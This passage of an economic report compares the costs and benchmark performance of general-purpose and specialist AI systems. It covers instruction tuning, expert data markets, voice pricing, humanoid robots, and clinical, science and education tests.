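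Much of Anthropic's revenue growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. A model that could only write software might have brought in much of the same revenue. Whether it would have cost much less to develop depends on how much its programming ability relies on broad pretraining, which the accounts don't cover.

The closest thing to a narrow system in these filings is Hailuo 02, which only makes video. The median estimate of its training cost is about $17 million, roughly what the Hailuo line earned in the first nine months of 2025, when it brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about 27 times as much, but that compares several models with one, at companies of very different sizes. Within MiniMax, Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 took about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025, so it may have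 cost about two-thirds as much to train as all the company's other models together.

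## What humanlike conversation, voice and bodies add to the cost

Training records, price lists and factory trials allow rough estimates of the separate costs of giving an AI system humanlike conversation, speech and a body.

### Turning a text predictor into an assistant

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it wrote more assignments of the same kind. When they asked what a list in some computer code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options.

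OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that about 40 contractors helped train. The contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests. The model then produced several answers to each of 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer.

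The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scored the answers. Nobody had to read them at this stage, so a modest amount of human judgement could guide a very large number of them. This training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing in some ordinary pretraining recovered most of the loss.

The compute figures are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

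| Stage | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating the written answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

If GPT-3's pretraining cost $7.1 million, as estimated earlier, and the chips ran equally efficiently throughout, the two extra stages would have cost about $127,000. The human work probably cost more. If each of the 46,000 sets of demonstrations and rankings took an hour and cost $50, a generous estimate for 2022, the total would be $2.3 million, about a third of the cost of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report only that the data and compute together, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

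Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In their judgment, the extra training improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did. The smaller model also needs far less compute per request. The contractors' preference doesn't mean the smaller model knew as much, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

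InstructGPT followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the contractors' examples. Ouyang and colleagues note that having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive. This finding is more useful for the break-even condition because it suggests that a developer who pays once for a cooperative manner gets it, at least partly, in fields that no contractor worked on.

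### The market for expert-made data

By 2026 developers were paying for more specialised human help. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford University. She questions a model first as a worried parent might, then in a doctor's jargon, and rewrites answers that seem misleading or alarmist. She works through Mercor, an American company that hires experts to grade models' answers against a scoring guide written by specialists in the field.

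Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it came from companies that build general-purpose models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts, or roughly $2.3 million a day. In February, Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) put the payments at over $1.5 million a day and the number of contractors at more than 30,000. That averages about $50 a day each, so most contractors can't be working full days at the $100 an hour or more reported in the press.

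These sums are small compared with spending on computing. Mercor's model-building customers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, together paid it about $560 million in those six months. Anthropic alone spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for research and internal use in the same period.

Mercor is only one supplier, and estimates for the whole market are much vaguer. Gold cites an analyst at the data company PitchBook who put the industry's worth at $17 billion or more, which could mean yearly sales or the value of the companies. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which summarises a Forbes report. EconoTimes adds that the sources give no separate figure for training environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises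 tasks. Mercor bought a company that designs them in July 2026.

Little of this money pays for conversational ability. Lawyers and doctors mostly teach models law and medicine, and developers buy their help for the same reason they buy reinforcement learning in general, to make models more capable. The developer of a narrow medical system would need many of the same doctors. Some of Chiao's corrections concern manner, such as how to avoid frightening a patient, but nobody reports the cost of those corrections separately. The InstructGPT figures are old, but they isolate the cost of conversation better than any newer ones.

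### What the training text would cost

General-purpose models learn to write like people from trillions of words that people wrote, most of which developers collected from the web without paying. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue that developers have avoided the largest human cost this way, and they estimate what it would cost to hire people to write the same amount of text from scratch.

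The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost $2.14 and a novel costs $150. Even so, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training for each of the 64 language models studied, released between 2016 and 2024. For GPT-4 the ratio was about 300. For eight of ten developers, the data would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and for three of them, more than a full year's revenue.

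The estimate is almost certainly lower than what the text cost to write. It puts the cost of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but producing the 15th edition cost $32 million. The estimate may also be far higher than what developers would have to pay, because the text already exists, people wrote it for other purposes, and one developer's use doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A newspaper reader pays a small part of the cost of the reporting, and a licence for training could work the same way.

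The same accounting would also make narrow systems look expensive. Relative to training compute, the protein structures used to train AlphaFold 2 cost far more than GPT-4's text would have. Free data has made both kinds of system cheaper to build. But a charge per word would probably affect broad language models most, because they use the most text.

### What speech requires

Users hardly notice a three-second wait for a written reply, but the same gap seems odd in speech. *SPEARBench* (2026) found that people answered a question after 742 milliseconds on average, while the voice models it tested took between 959 and 2,724.

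A voice system also has to tell a pause for thought from the end of a sentence, stop when the user interrupts, and keep going when the user only murmurs agreement. A system that waits longer is less likely to interrupt, but it replies later. *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes a system that processes speech in short chunks and took turns most accurately with chunks of 1.2 seconds. Its developers chose 0.6 seconds because longer chunks made replies too slow. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 talked over the other speaker in 23.6% of SPEARBench's samples, though only by 431 milliseconds on average.

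OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs the company has tried for voice conversation. The original ChatGPT voice feature chained three models together, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. Each step added delay and could lose information, such as the speaker's tone. The next design handled sound in a single model, but that model waited for silence before it replied, so it could interrupt a user who had only paused briefly. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. It passes difficult questions to a stronger text model and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back.

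This division of work limits the fixed cost of a voice. OpenAI can replace the text model behind GPT-Live without rebuilding the voice, and spread the cost of the voice over the more than 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week. *DuplexCascade* suggests that natural turn-taking can be cheap to add. It lightly fine-tuned an existing text model on a small number of written dialogues, and the model largely kept its other abilities.

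### The price of a spoken minute

Voice costs more than text each time it is used. OpenAI and Google both sell models that accept either, so their prices can be compared within one model. These are prices per million tokens from August and September 2026.

| Model | Text in | Audio in | Text out | Audio out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-realtime-2.1 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $24.00 | $64.00 |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime-2.1-mini | $0.60 | $10.00 | $2.40 | $20.00 |
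| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | $0.75 | $3.00 | $4.50 | $12.00 |

The gap is wider than the table shows because speech takes more tokens than the same words in text. Google counts 25 audio tokens per second, or 1,500 a minute, while a minute of speech at 150 words is only about 200 tokens as text. A minute of speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live therefore costs 1.8 cents, and the same words in text cost 0.09 cents, a twentieth as much. A ten-minute conversation in which each side talks half the time costs about 11 cents by voice and half a cent in text, excluding any charge for reprocessing earlier parts of the conversation.

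GPT-Live-1 costs 5 cents a minute, and developers pay separately for the text model behind it, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A ten-minute call would therefore cost 50 cents, plus the text model's charge for, say, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 2,000.

| Text model behind the voice | Voice | Text model | Voice as share of the total |
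|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.50 | $0.30 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.50 | $0.06 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.003 | 99% |

For a simple job such as booking a table, nearly the whole bill is for the humanlike voice. Prices include whatever profit the company makes, so the underlying costs may differ less than the prices do.

Single-purpose speech tools are mostly cheaper. OpenAI charges 0.45 cents a minute to transcribe a recording, 1.7 cents to transcribe live speech and 3.4 cents to translate it live. The nearly fourfold difference between the first two prices gives some idea of how much speed adds to the cost. Google's live translator, however, costs more than its broader Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at about 3.7 cents a minute against 2.3 cents if the sound runs in both directions throughout.

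### What a humanoid robot costs

Dennett expected conscious robots to cost too much because of their innumerable parts. Robots that are humanlike only in shape are already on sale. Money.bg's *Роботи вършат човешка работа над седмица без спиране* gives a price of $50,000 to $80,000. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* cites a study by the consultancy NEXERY that gives 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns for a humanoid "system", or roughly $105,000 to $235,000 at about 21 crowns to the dollar. The higher range may include more than the robot itself.

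Prices are falling, but people in the industry disagree about how far they can fall. According to Money.bg, Goldman Sachs found that production costs had fallen 40% in a year, when the bank had expected 15% to 20%. NEXERY expects a system to cost about 1.3 million crowns by the end of the decade. The head of humanoid robotics in North America at Schaeffler, a large parts maker, told 머니투데이's *연구실 나와 돈 벌 시간"… 로봇, 산업화 열쇠는 '대량생산'* (2026) that current methods can't produce hundreds of thousands of robots. He wants manufacturers to standardise gears, motors and actuators, the parts that move the joints, so that prices can fall as they did for cars.

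Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project and has since founded several robot companies, thinks physical limits will keep robot prices from falling very far, because a machine that lifts real loads can't shrink the way computer chips did (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Today's robots may be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four, from $50,000–$80,000 to $12,500–$20,000. The compute needed to train a model to a given score has been falling faster than that every year.

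### Humanoids against single-purpose machines

Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place, with a gripper or tool for one job. So far, comparisons with humanoids come mainly from robot makers and their customers.

| Robot and job | Humanoid | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kuavo, loading wheel-bearing parts in China | 35 to 40 seconds a cycle | Skilled worker 15 seconds, fixed arm as little as 10 |
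| Figure 02, loading sheet metal at BMW in South Carolina | About 50 seconds a part | None published |
| Figure 03, sorting parcels in a ten-hour contest | 2.83 seconds a parcel | Human intern 2.79 seconds |
| UBTech Walker S2, moving and stacking | 30% to 50% of a worker's output | Worker 100% |

The Kuavo figures come from City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The UBTech figure is the company's own, reported by Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The May 2026 parcel contest was a demonstration by Figure, the robot's maker, and sorting parcels on a belt suits a robot well. Three Figure robots also took turns at the same job for 200 hours without a hardware failure.

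Speed matters to cost because a factory pays for finished parts. By the Kuavo figures, one fixed arm can do the work of 3.5 to 4 humanoids, which at $50,000 to $80,000 each would cost $175,000 to $320,000. The arm is cheaper if its price, installation and any rebuilding of the line total less than that. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that a robotic welding cell in a car plant is cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders. The arm's speed gives it no advantage if the line needs only one part every 40 seconds, because a single humanoid could keep up.

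The cost per part depends just as much on how long the robot lasts. Figure 02 loaded 90,000 parts at BMW in about 1,250 hours over eleven months. If a $65,000 robot lasted only that long, it would cost 72 cents a part before electricity, repairs and supervision. If it lasted 20,000 hours at the same speed, it would cost 4.5 cents a part.

Money.bg reports that a humanoid in an American warehouse pays for itself in 12 to 18 months, but Centrum.cz points out that nobody has yet published evidence of such a payback on a factory line. Some humanoids do have regular jobs, such as Agility Robotics' Digit, which works full shifts in a warehouse of the clothing company Spanx, according to 머니투데이.

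### The price of movement data

Language model developers could start with centuries of existing text, but robot developers have no comparable store of movements and have to record them. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the usual method, in which a person steers a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times and a network learns to imitate the recordings. Three hundred 30-second recordings take only two and a half hours, but the resulting skill does not carry over well to other tasks, so the expense comes from repeating the process.

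The Kuavo robots needed about 15,000 rounds of practice to grip parts between 80 and 120 millimetres across. If each round took as long as a loading cycle, the practice took about 170 hours of robot time. Engineers also kept adjusting the grip and the software, and oil on the floor and changes in the light then required more data from the working line. This work makes up the adaptation cost, a, in the break-even condition, and robots incur it again with every new kind of part.

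Tesla and Figure hope to escape it by learning from video. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. Brooks thinks this records the wrong data, because hands depend on touch. A woman in a Swedish experiment took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long after the researchers numbed her fingertips. He thinks speech recognition and language models succeeded partly because engineers had long known how to record sound and text. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch.

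A reader of the essay objected that critics once made a similar case against language models, which learned to use words without seeing or feeling anything. Brooks admits that the models' success surprised him. The same reader conceded that no movement data exists on the scale of the internet, and that collecting it by hand could cost trillions of dollars.

### Is the human shape worth paying for?

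The case for a humanoid body is that it could in principle start work in places designed for people, with no rebuilding. Most car plants have aisles, shelves and tools made for human workers, and Centrum.cz reports that rebuilding such a plant for conventional robots often costs more than the robots. City News Service reports that small firms change their production lines too often for fixed arms to pay off, and that ordinary arms struggle with soft packages. Figure's chief executive describes the choice as one between millions of kinds of robot that each do one task and one humanoid that does millions. This argument applies the break-even condition to machinery, and it holds only if the humanoid can switch tasks cheaply.

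So far, humanoid robots can't reliably switch between different jobs. At BMW, Figure 02 did one job in an area prepared for it. A person has to change the Walker S2's hands between tasks. Vedomosti describes a robot that carries loads one day and could soon be welding, but City News Service says humanoids are not expected to weld, paint or assemble wiring in car factories for at least another eight years.

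Brooks also objects to walking robots on safety grounds. A walking robot stays upright by putting a lot of energy into its legs, and if it falls, that energy goes into whatever the legs hit. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass, and the energy involved, by about eight. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A factory that has to fence the robot off loses much of the advantage of a machine that fits in among people.

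Brooks expects that companies will still call their robots "humanoid" as they abandon the human shape, first by replacing legs with wheels and later by using whatever hands and sensors suit the job. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction. But some manufacturers already use wheels. The Aeon robot that BMW is testing in Leipzig has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base, and Apptronik sells its Apollo robot with either legs or wheels.

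Conversation is cheap to add to a general model, because one round of training serves every user and a conversational answer costs no more to produce than any other answer of the same length. A voice is also cheap to add, but each minute of use costs extra. Bodies are expensive, and better software can't remove that cost because each robot has to be built. A million humanoids at $50,000 each would cost $50 billion.

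## General and specialist models tested on the same tasks

Software is easier to compare than robots, because testers can give a general-purpose model and a specialist the same questions. These tests are the best check on the break-even condition's assumption that a general system does each task as well as the narrow system it replaces. Nearly all the specialists tested are general models with further training in one field, so most of the results show the effect of that training, and few cover systems built from scratch for one field.

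### Finance, programming and medical examinations

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on roughly half financial text, much of it from Bloomberg's own archive, and half general text. Training used 512 chips for about 53 days, or 650,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. Later that year researchers from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan tested GPT-4 on the same publicly available finance tests. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of the questions in a test on company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT, and was also better at judging whether financial news was good or bad. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places in financial documents.

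GPT-4's final training run cost at least thirty times as much as BloombergGPT's. Revenue from finance customers alone might never have covered that cost, but OpenAI also had customers in many other industries. GPT-4 was probably also much larger than BloombergGPT, so the comparison doesn't show that training on financial data was useless.

OpenAI later ran a closer comparison between two of its own models. It had trained o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Following a strategy that engineers wrote by hand, the system generated thousands of candidate programs, tried them on test inputs, and chose up to 50 per problem to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. OpenAI's more general o3 scored 396 on the same problems, which would have earned a gold medal, without a hand-written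 strategy. On the contest site Codeforces, o1-ioi reached a rating of 2,214 with its strategies and o3 reached 2,724 without them.

o3 attempted the olympiad problems after the contest was over, and it too had learned from programming exercises, so the comparison is between a specialist and a stronger model with much of the specialist's training folded in. The dates matter more for cost. The olympiad took place in September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 that December. Whatever the hand-built strategy cost, it had about three months to pay for itself.

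The same happened early on in medicine. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes how GPT-4 reached 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, with no extra medical training. The gain came from Medprompt, which shows the model similar solved questions and combines several attempts at each answer. Medprompt avoids the fixed cost of extra training, but the repeated attempts make each use more expensive.

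### Science and teaching

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question came with real evidence, such as a microscope image or a spectrum, and they removed or rewrote questions that a model could answer from the text alone. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model 29.0%.

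All four science models come from one family, Intern, because few science models can handle images. The gap could therefore be due to that family's size or training method as easily as its specialisation, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They work at Alibaba, whose own Qwen models are among the general ones. The testers counted refusals as wrong answers, which lowered the general group's scores because Anthropic's Claude models declined some questions about viruses.

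In education, *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with two versions of InnoSpark, a model trained further for teaching. Three of the test's authors had also helped to develop InnoSpark, so they had reason to hope it would score higher. The table shows the average score for each group.

| Part of the test | Seven general models | Two education models |
|---|---|---|
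| Knowledge, reasoning and mathematics | 88.3 | 71.1 |
| Practical teaching | 89.1 | 87.4 |
| Judgement about what helps a pupil | 72.8 | 65.6 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the education models lead neither of the two teaching parts. But they trail by 17 points in general ability and by less than 2 in practical teaching, where both education models beat two of the general models. Their further training may have made up for most of a weaker foundation. The practical part has only 45 items, so a 2-point difference means little in either direction.

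A version of InnoSpark with additional safety training scored higher on safety than the other version (87.6 against 78.0) but lower on general ability (68.0 against 74.2). This is consistent with negative transfer.

### Comparing a model with its own specialist version

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing a specialist model with the general model it was built from, because the two are roughly the same size and age. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text in nine languages. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The models saw only the title in one condition and also received summaries of the original studies in another.

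| Test | General model | Score | Medical version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BRIDGE*, out of 100 | Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 | MedGemma 27B | 40.8 |
| *BRIDGE* | Qwen2.5 72B | 41.6 | HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 41.0 |
| *BRIDGE* | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | UltraMedical 8B | 20.2 |
| *MedMeta*, title only, out of 5 | Gemma 27B | 1.77 | MedGemma 27B | 2.17 |
| *MedMeta*, with summaries | Gemma 27B | 2.58 | MedGemma 27B | 2.72 |

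Medical training changed scores on the clinical tasks by between −9 and +1 points, and the one gain is small enough to be chance. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance of other medical models to the older general models they were built on. If a medical model is built on last year's general model, its medical training has to make up for a year of general progress before it can outperform a current general model.

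Medical models lost some points for reasons that had little to do with medical knowledge. When Wu and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, the score of OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model, rose from 14.2 to 33.1. They suggest that examples help most with models trained on a narrow range of instructions. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives forgetting, the loss of general reasoning during further training, as one possible reason why most medical models trailed the best general ones.

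In MedMeta, medical training raised the score by 0.40 when the models had no summaries. Supplying the summaries raised the score of Gemma without medical training by 0.81, twice as much, and cut the specialist's lead to 0.14, which is not statistically significant. A hospital with a limited budget would do better to give a general model the right documents than to pay for medical training. But when Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the summaries, both models presented the false claims as true and scored about 1 out of 5.

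### The dispute over clinical tools

On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study from NYU Langone, a hospital and medical school in New York, that started a dispute about specialist AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute. Eric Oermann and his colleagues compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products made for clinicians. One was OpenEvidence, which the company says an estimated 40% of American physicians use. The other was UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher of a standard medical reference work.

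According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, general models outperformed specialist medical tools in all three parts of a study. On licensing-examination questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of simulated health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. A panel of three AI models graded both of these parts.

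The journal's reviewers objected that general models had probably seen the public questions and answers during training, so the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve physicians graded the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians graded each answer. The general models again scored higher. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, told Spichak that this kind of grading favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational. She and Adam Rodman, another outside commenter and a physician, still found this test the most compelling part of the study.

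OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It repeated the point about leaked answers and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and been refused. Oermann replied that his team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the study from the released sample of questions, and that the study lacked a rigorous standard for a correct clinical answer.

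Later in June, a second team reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence in one week. They collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with web search switched on for the general models. Then 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty, without knowing which tool had written each answer.

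The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy it was +25 for OpenEvidence, −2 for both Gemini and Claude, and −21 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources. Its lead was largest for quality of sources, at +39. Many comparisons were close. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 45% of the time and less accurate 15% of the time, and saw little difference in the remaining 40%.

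No one on Feng's team is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and the statistician did not know which system was which. But the company helped to design the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the task. Those without an OpenEvidence account also ranked OpenEvidence first, though by a smaller margin for accuracy (+23, against +34 among account holders), so familiarity explains only part of the result.

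Each study drew its real questions from users of one kind of tool. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU questions came from an organisation's own ChatGPT, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. Physicians may take different problems to general and specialist tools. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model.

Results also depend on how answers are graded. On HealthBench, OpenEvidence trailed GPT by 25 points in the NYU study, where graders used a fixed scoring guide. It won on all five measures when Feng's physicians directly compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions. The models and samples differed somewhat, but a swing that large suggests that the two grading methods reward different qualities. AI judges that made the same head-to-head choices generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so human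 judgement as such doesn't explain the difference.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) published a third result in November, in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. The team, from hospitals and universities mostly in Shandong, China, wrote 1,536 items in Chinese and tested ten systems. The medical model Baichuan-M4 scored highest, at 0.563 out of 1. OpenEvidence, at 0.449, practically tied with the best general model, Kimi K3, at 0.446.

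The ranking depended on the kind of question. On recall of medical guidelines, all ten systems scored at least 97.5%, so that test did not distinguish them. On written cases that state the problem, Baichuan-M4 led with 0.658 and OpenEvidence came seventh. On raw laboratory reports, where the system has to identify the problem itself, OpenEvidence led with 0.447. Many of the points on those reports depended on naming a supporting source, which suits a product designed to cite the literature. The team used OpenEvidence through its website and the other systems under fixed conditions, and it draws no conclusion about medical systems as a class.

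| Study | Who ran it | Source of the questions | Result for specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Langone | Hospital researchers, whom OpenEvidence accuses of having a rival product | Two public tests and an internal ChatGPT | Behind all three general models |
| Feng and colleagues | University researchers; OpenEvidence ran and paid for the survey | OpenEvidence users and HealthBench | First of four |
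| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese hospitals and universities | Guidelines, written cases and laboratory records | First and second of ten |

A smaller test suggests that general and specialist models perform about equally well. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. The specialist tool OpenEvidence and Microsoft's general assistant Copilot scored highest, with ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind.

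The evidence best supports the view that a good specialist product does modestly better than a general model on the questions its users ask, though the lead may not carry over to other questions. None of these studies measured whether patients did better or reported the cost of building or running OpenEvidence. A hospital would need to know both to decide which to buy.

### What a small specialist saves

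Specialist models have a clearer advantage in price. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested models on 3,076 medical questions and found that the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. The smallest model tested, MedGemma 4B, beat three of the five other small models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper that introduced MedGemma, reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the 4B version and the most expensive model in its comparison. Larger, more expensive models often scored higher, but MedGemma beat much larger ones on medical image tasks and lost only a little performance on tests of general ability.

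In a study of shipping, researchers trained a small model to answer questions about vessel movements. They estimated that running the service with it would cost $8,400 a year, compared with $2.19 million with a large commercial model, a 261-fold difference. That would save about $6,000 a day. If preparing the small model cost $100,000, an illustrative figure, the savings would cover it in 17 days.

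The small model was right 75% of the time, and its mistakes also cost money. If the service answers ten million questions a year and the large model would be right 85% of the time, the small model makes a million more mistakes a year. These would outweigh the saving if they cost more than $2.18 each on average. The extra mistakes might be acceptable for a search tool whose results a person reads, but not for a system that reroutes ships.

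A specialist vision model can be both cheaper to run and more accurate than a general one. Al-Hamadani's *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* compares YOLO, a family of small object detectors, with the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. YOLO found 91.2% of common objects correctly and Gemini 68.5%. But people must first draw boxes around thousands of examples to train YOLO, at an estimated $10,800 for 100 kinds of object, while Gemini needs only the objects' names. The paper estimates that YOLO becomes cheaper overall after 55 million images, or about 151,000 a day for a year.

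That threshold implies a saving of 0.02 cents an image. It leaves out the value of the extra correct answers, which can matter more. If each one is worth a tenth of a cent and each image contains one object, the break-even point falls to about 26 million images. At one cent it falls to 4.4 million. But YOLO can't detect a kind of object that nobody labelled for it, so a shop whose stock changes every week would have to keep paying for labels.

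### Which costs several fields can share

A company that wants small specialist models in several fields has to decide how much training they should share, since it pays for shared training only once. Grangier and colleagues at Apple studied this choice in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model? Plan Early!* (2024). They started with a large general collection of text and a little text from each field, and required the final models to be small enough to run cheaply.

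If the company can afford a separate pretraining run for each field, they recommend selecting the parts of the general collection that most resemble the field's own text and training a small model on those. The small models then share only the collection. If the company can afford only one pretraining run, they propose training one large network that can be converted into a different small network for each field. The large network is then a shared cost, and each new field adds only the cost of conversion and some fine-tuning.

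Suppose, for illustration, that a small pretraining run for one field costs $1 million, a large shared run costs $4 million, and adapting the shared network to each field costs $50,000. Separate runs cost less for up to four fields, and the shared network costs less from the fifth onward. This is the same break-even condition on a smaller scale, except that the shared network doesn't serve customers, so its size adds to the fixed cost but not to the cost per use.

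### Why specialists need a general teacher

Many small specialist models already rely on a large general model that belongs to somebody else. In the shipping project, a typical case, the researchers started with tracking records, which are rows of positions and times. Training a language model on them required questions with good answers, and the researchers used large general models to write these.

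People could write the question-and-answer pairs instead, but 20,000 pairs at ten minutes each would cost about $333,000 if the writers earned $100 an hour, a rate that experts can charge for such work. A general model can write the same number for a tiny fraction of that, and people then only have to check a sample.

Tests are built in much the same way. For *ELBench*, experts wrote a small set of examples, several general models generated many variations of them, software removed duplicates and obvious errors, and specialists reviewed the rest. The first and last steps need skilled labour, but the amount grows much more slowly than the data.

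A specialist built this way may inherit its teacher's mistakes, especially where nobody checks for them, and it becomes outdated when a better teacher appears. Its price also excludes the cost of building the teacher. Such a specialist therefore belongs on the general system's side of the break-even condition, as a form of adaptation that costs more upfront and much less per use.

### Where narrow systems still lead

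Chess is the clearest case. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, which o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the final and estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated above 3,600 on lists that compare computer programs. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, a gap of 2,400 points would mean that the weaker side could expect about one point in a million games. General models have improved since, and one that can run software can use Stockfish itself. A version of Stockfish that beats every human runs on an ordinary phone, so even an equally strong general model would be a wasteful way to choose a move.

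Weather forecasting is a more valuable example. GraphCast, which cost about $43,000 to train at the flat rate used earlier, beat the main conventional forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip. The European Centre began running its own AI forecasting system daily in February 2025. General models can explain such a forecast to a farmer, but they get the numbers from systems like these.

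The same division of work holds for protein structure. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 take a sequence of chemical units and predict the position of each atom. In the 2024 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not published, the leading groups built on AlphaFold. A general model asked about a protein's shape does best by running one of these programs or looking up its stored predictions.

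### Why these leads last

Jiang and colleagues argue that specialisation has had the most lasting benefits where a computer can easily check the answer, such as in competition mathematics, programming and clinical diagnosis. Good teaching has no agreed right answer, so further training has no clear target. Easy checking explains why a specialist can improve quickly, but not why it should stay ahead. A developer of general models can train on the same kind of score, as OpenAI did with o3, and programming is now among general models' strongest skills.

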